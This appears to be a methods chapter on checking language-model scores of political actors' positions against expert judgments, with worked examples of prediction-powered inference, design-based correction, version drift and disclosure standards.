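The sample of actors that humans check has to be random, because analysts tend to pick actors they already know something about. Models usually score those actors most accurately, so checking them would make the scores look more accurate overall than they are. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera warn that checking the most recent or easiest cases for convenience will invalidate the statistical correction described below.

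A published expert survey can show whether the method works at all, but it can't fully replace a random sample because it leaves out some kinds of actors. Those actors need new expert scores. Corti and Siraj scored 41 manifestos but couldn't compare 16 of them with the Chapel Hill survey. These came from European party families, joint lists of several parties, and national parties outside the survey. The models' average offset on the other 25 might not apply to any of them.

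Every actor must have some chance of selection, though the chances can differ. Suppose a dataset has 160 well-known actors and 60 obscure ones, and the analyst draws ten at random from each group. The model's scores are on average 0.3 points too high for the well-known actors and 2.0 points too high for the obscure ones. The plain average of the twenty errors is 1.15 points, but this gives the obscure actors too much weight. Weighting each group by its size in the dataset gives (160 × 0.3 + 60 × 2.0) / 220, or 0.76 points.

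Experts should give their scores before they see the model's. An expert who sees a 60 may adjust it to 55 without asking whether the actor belongs at 35. The experts also need the same scale, definitions and date as the model. Otherwise, part of the measured error will come from asking them different questions.

If the goal is to correct an average, having one expert score each of many actors is better than having several experts score each of a few. Suppose the experts can supply 40 scores in total, the model's errors have a variance of 2, and an individual expert's errors have a variance of 4. The standard error of the measured offset is √((2 + 4) / 40), or 0.39, with one expert for each of 40 actors, and √((2 + 1) / 10), or 0.55, with four experts for each of ten actors.

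The check assumes that the experts' errors are independent. If one person scores all 40 actors and places everyone too far to the right, that person's bias will look like an error in the model, so several people should divide the scoring.

### Correcting an average

Suppose a model alone scores 200 actors on a scale from 0 to 10, and its scores average 6.0. The model and the experts both score 20 other actors, drawn at random from the same population, and the model's scores are 0.8 points higher on average. Subtracting 0.8 from 6.0 gives a corrected mean of 5.2. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, show that the standard error of this kind of estimate is

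standard error = √(s_D² / n + s_M² / N)

Here s_D is the standard deviation of the differences between the model's and the experts' scores, n is the number of actors that both scored, s_M is the standard deviation of the model's scores, and N is the number of actors that only the model scored. If s_D is 1.5 and s_M is 2.0, the standard error is √(2.25/20 + 4/200), or about 0.36, and the 95 percent interval is roughly 4.5 to 5.9.

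The analyst could also ignore the model and average the 20 expert scores. If these have a standard deviation of 2.2, the standard error is 2.2/√20, or about 0.49. Experts alone would have to score about 37 actors to reach the standard error of 0.36 obtained with the model's scores, so using the model saves them from scoring 17 more. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the small check sample, so having the model score thousands more actors would lower the standard error only to about 0.34.

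The method is much older than language models. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, shows that the corrected mean is algebraically the same as an estimator that survey statisticians published in 1976. Mozer points out that researchers can therefore also use those statisticians' later work, such as methods for dividing a sample among groups.

A poor model can make the estimate worse. If the differences in the example had a standard deviation of 2.5, the standard error would be 0.58, and the 20 expert scores alone would be more precise. *PPI++* (2023) solves this with an adjustable weight on the model's scores, set according to how good those scores are. A weight of 1 gives the corrected mean above, and a weight of 0 uses only the expert scores.

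Analysts can also work out beforehand how many actors the experts need to score. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) derives formulas for this. For a simple average, rearranging the standard error gives

n = s_D² / (target² − s_M² / N)

A target of 0.25 would take 53 expert-scored actors with the model and 78 without it. The analyst has to guess s_D in advance, perhaps from a small pilot.

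The correction works only if the analyst produces the model's scores without using the check sample. An analyst who rewrites the prompt until the model matches the 20 expert scores will measure a smaller offset for those actors, but the offset for the other 200 may be as large as before. The corrected mean estimates the average score the experts would have given all the actors, so it keeps any mistake that all the experts share.

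### Comparing groups of actors

Subtracting the same number from every score doesn't change the gap between two groups. Suppose the model's scores are 1.6 points too high for companies and correct for campaign groups, and the dataset has equal numbers of each. Subtracting the average error of 0.8 from every score still leaves the gap wrong by 1.6 points. The analyst has to use the check sample to estimate the error in each group separately. With ten expert-scored actors and a hundred others in each group, and the same standard deviations as before, the standard error of the corrected gap would be about 0.73. Comparing groups therefore takes many more expert scores than estimating one average.

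Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, extend the correction to regressions, which can relate scores to several traits at once. They call their method design-based supervised learning. It first predicts each actor's expert score from the model's score and other known facts, such as the type of organisation. It then calculates

corrected score = g + (R / π) × (Y − g)

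where g is the prediction, Y is the expert's score, π is the actor's chance of being in the check sample, and R is 1 if the actor was in it and 0 if not. The researcher uses the corrected scores in the regression.

For example, suppose a model predicts 6 for each of ten actors and experts would give each of them 5. The experts score one actor, and each actor has a one-in-ten chance of being selected. The selected actor's corrected score is 6 + (5 − 6)/0.1, or −4, and the other nine keep their 6. The ten corrected scores average 5, which matches the average the experts would give. Dividing by 0.1 counts the selected actor's error ten times because that actor represents itself and the nine that nobody checked.

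In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, labels were 90 percent accurate, but without the correction, intervals that should have contained the true value 95 percent of the time contained it only 40 percent of the time. They also tested the method on real datasets, including one in which a model labelled 500 texts for misinformation with 77.6 percent accuracy. The model's estimate of the share of misinformation was off by about 9 percentage points. With 100 expert labels, the corrected estimate was typically off by 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the expert labels alone. For toxic language, where the model was right only 56.6 percent of the time, the typical error was 4.9 points with the model's labels and 5.0 without them, so the model contributed almost nothing.

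The correction also fixed the reversed finding about uncivil tweets. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera applied it to each model's labels, and every estimate came within about 0.02 of the one based on human labels. But when they used human labels for only a tenth of the tweets, the intervals were wide, ranging from 0.30 with the best model to 0.46 with the worst, compared with 0.25 for the human-labelled tweets alone.

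Combining three downloadable models, with weights learned from human labels, gave a narrower interval, but it was about as wide as the interval from the human-labelled tweets alone. A researcher could therefore have left out the language models on that question without losing precision. The models did somewhat better on two other datasets, but a researcher can't know whether they will help without a check sample.

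The same approach works for simulated members of a group. *The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) treats human answers as the standard and a model's predictions as extra observations that may or may not be informative. A farmers' union testing two ways of presenting a deal could ask a few hundred real members and have a model predict the reactions of many more. Van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package*, provide free software for analysing such experiments.

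### Checking a pivotal actor

None of these corrections can fix an individual actor's score. The −4 in the example above falls outside the scale and is useful only as part of an average. Egami and colleagues say their method is not designed for research that needs individual classifications.

Subtracting the average offset doesn't help much either. In the example with 220 actors, the differences between the model's scores and the experts' had a standard deviation of 1.5. If the errors follow a bell curve, about a third of the actors would still be more than 1.5 points from the experts' scores after the analyst subtracted 0.8 from every score. If the finance ministry is one of them, the forecast may be badly wrong even though the average is right.

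A pivotal actor therefore needs its own human check. The analyst should ask several people who have dealt with the actor recently to score its position and explain what their score is based on. If one expert cites a meeting last month and another relies on the actor's position during the previous government, the first score should carry more weight. Where good evidence supports two different scores, the analyst can run the forecast with each and report both results.

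The random sample is meant to catch unexpected errors among the remaining actors. Suppose a map has four pivotal actors and sixteen others, and the model has badly misplaced three of the sixteen. A random sample of six from that group will miss all three about one time in five. With the four pivotal actors included, the experts are already scoring ten of the twenty, so for a single bill it may be simpler to ask them about all twenty. The model can still save time by finding documents and preparing a draft, and it can provide a second estimate where the experts disagree.

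### When the provider changes the model

A check applies only to the version of the model that the analyst tested, and companies often change or withdraw versions. Barrie, Palmer and Spirling (2024) gave the same labelling tasks to the same models repeatedly over several months. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera report that the results varied enough to affect later statistical estimates, and varied more than those of human coders. Only a Llama model that the researchers ran on their own computers varied less than the human coders. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera consider the comparison with people somewhat unfair, because it used several models but only one pool of human coders.

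Repeated runs of the same model version usually give similar results, but those results can be consistently poor. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera ran one downloadable model, Gemma 4, three times and got accuracy scores of 0.5128, 0.5124 and 0.5144, where 1 is perfect.

Timoneda and Vallejo Vera point out that some commercial model names, such as those ending in "latest", always refer to the newest version. Corti and Siraj used exact names for this reason. Two of their three names include a date, as in gpt-4o-2024-11-20, but the third, gemini-2.5-pro, has no date, so Google could change the model without changing the name. Corti and Siraj also saved the models' raw answers, because even a fixed commercial version may not give the same answer twice.

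Saved answers let other people check the calculations after a model is no longer available. To rerun the scoring, they need a model they can download. In Lorenz and Fritz's tests of simulated panels, the downloadable models GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 were about as accurate as GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. A third downloadable model, Llama 4 Maverick, was clearly worse on one of the three tests.

A change of model version matters most when an analyst updates a map during a long negotiation. Suppose an association scored 40 in March and 48 in September. If the September model scores the March documents at 46, six of the eight points come from the change of model and two from a shift in the association's position. The analyst should therefore keep the old documents and score them again whenever the model changes.

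The source files need checking as well. Corti and Siraj's estimate for the Italian party Lega rests on only 22 sentences, because the PDF of the party's manifesto contained corrupted text. When they removed the problematic documents step by step and repeated their comparison with the experts, the rank correlations stayed between 0.79 and 0.88. The faulty files hardly affected the overall result, but an analyst interested in Lega would have had a poor estimate without knowing it.

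### What to publish

The American Political Science Association has an initiative on data access and research transparency. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera regard the disclosure standards that leading journals already have as a minimum, and say that reporting remains poor, especially for work with language models. They propose that researchers disclose

- the model's name, exact version and any modifications, with the date of access
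- the full final prompt, including definitions, examples and the required form of the answer
- a summary of the other prompts they tested
- the settings, the software and the number of repeated runs
- any additional data used to train the model, and whether other people can obtain the data, code and outputs.

A map of actors should also give a source for each score, or note that the score came from the model's memory. The record should include the experts' scores too, with the date each expert answered. If an official who describes a ministry's private position needs anonymity, the analyst can publish the score and say only that it came from an interview.

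A second team won't reproduce every score exactly. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera suggest judging a replication by whether its results fall within a margin that the researchers set in advance, such as two standard deviations from the original average. To apply this test to a map of actors, the original team would have to run the scoring several times and report how much the scores and the forecast varied.

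### Matching the checks to the use

D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi (2026), in *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples*, argue that the right test depends on how a researcher plans to use the data. They distinguish three properties. Predictive validity means that the simulated answers match the real answers of the same individuals. Distributional validity means that the answers as a whole have the right average, spread and shape. Substantive validity means that the answers preserve the relationships a researcher wants to study, such as differences between countries.

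One study tested four models on a 2024 Eurobarometer survey about attitudes to AI, using the profiles of more than 10,000 real respondents. On general attitudes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the smallest errors in predicting individuals' answers. Its answers correlated with the real ones at 0.40, compared with 0.52 for a statistical model trained on real answers. But Claude's answers varied only 54 percent as much as the real ones, while GPT-4.1 mini's varied 85 percent as much. On workplace uses of AI, Claude's country averages correlated with the real ones at 0.65 and GPT-4.1 mini's at only 0.19. The better model therefore depends on whether a researcher needs the spread of opinion or the differences between countries.

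The framework also suits maps of actors, although D'Ecclesiis and colleagues developed it for survey respondents. Predictive validity matters for scoring a single ministry, distributional validity for measuring how polarized a policy field is, and substantive validity for testing whether companies and campaign groups want different things. The framework has no threshold for sufficient accuracy, so the analyst has to set one based on the decision the map will inform.

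A good result on one issue doesn't carry over to the next. *Validating language models as study participants* (2025) makes this point about simulated participants, and recommends adjusting the estimates with a small amount of human data instead of relying on past success.

Using a model to fill gaps in an expert survey requires particular care, because the gaps are usually for obscure actors, and models are also weaker on those. The analyst should choose some of the gaps at random and look for specialists who know those actors, even outside the original panel.

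The table lists the checks that each use requires. All of them also need a record of the model, prompt and sources.

| Use | Checks required |
|---|---|
| First draft of a map | A source for each score where one exists, and blanks where the model has no evidence. Someone who knows the policy area corrects the draft before anyone uses it in a forecast. |
| Filling gaps | Expert scores for a random selection of the missing actors. A label on every score that came from a model. |
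| Ranking many actors | A random check sample that includes obscure actors. Rank correlations within each type of actor as well as overall. The same ranking from other models and prompts. |
| Scoring one pivotal actor | Scores from several people who know the actor and haven't seen the model's score. A recent document or event that supports the score. A forecast for each plausible value. |
| Replacing a panel outright | A random check sample on the same issue, large enough to measure the error for each type of actor. Separate human checks of all pivotal actors. Tests for leakage. Errors small enough for the decision. A new check for each new issue or model version. |
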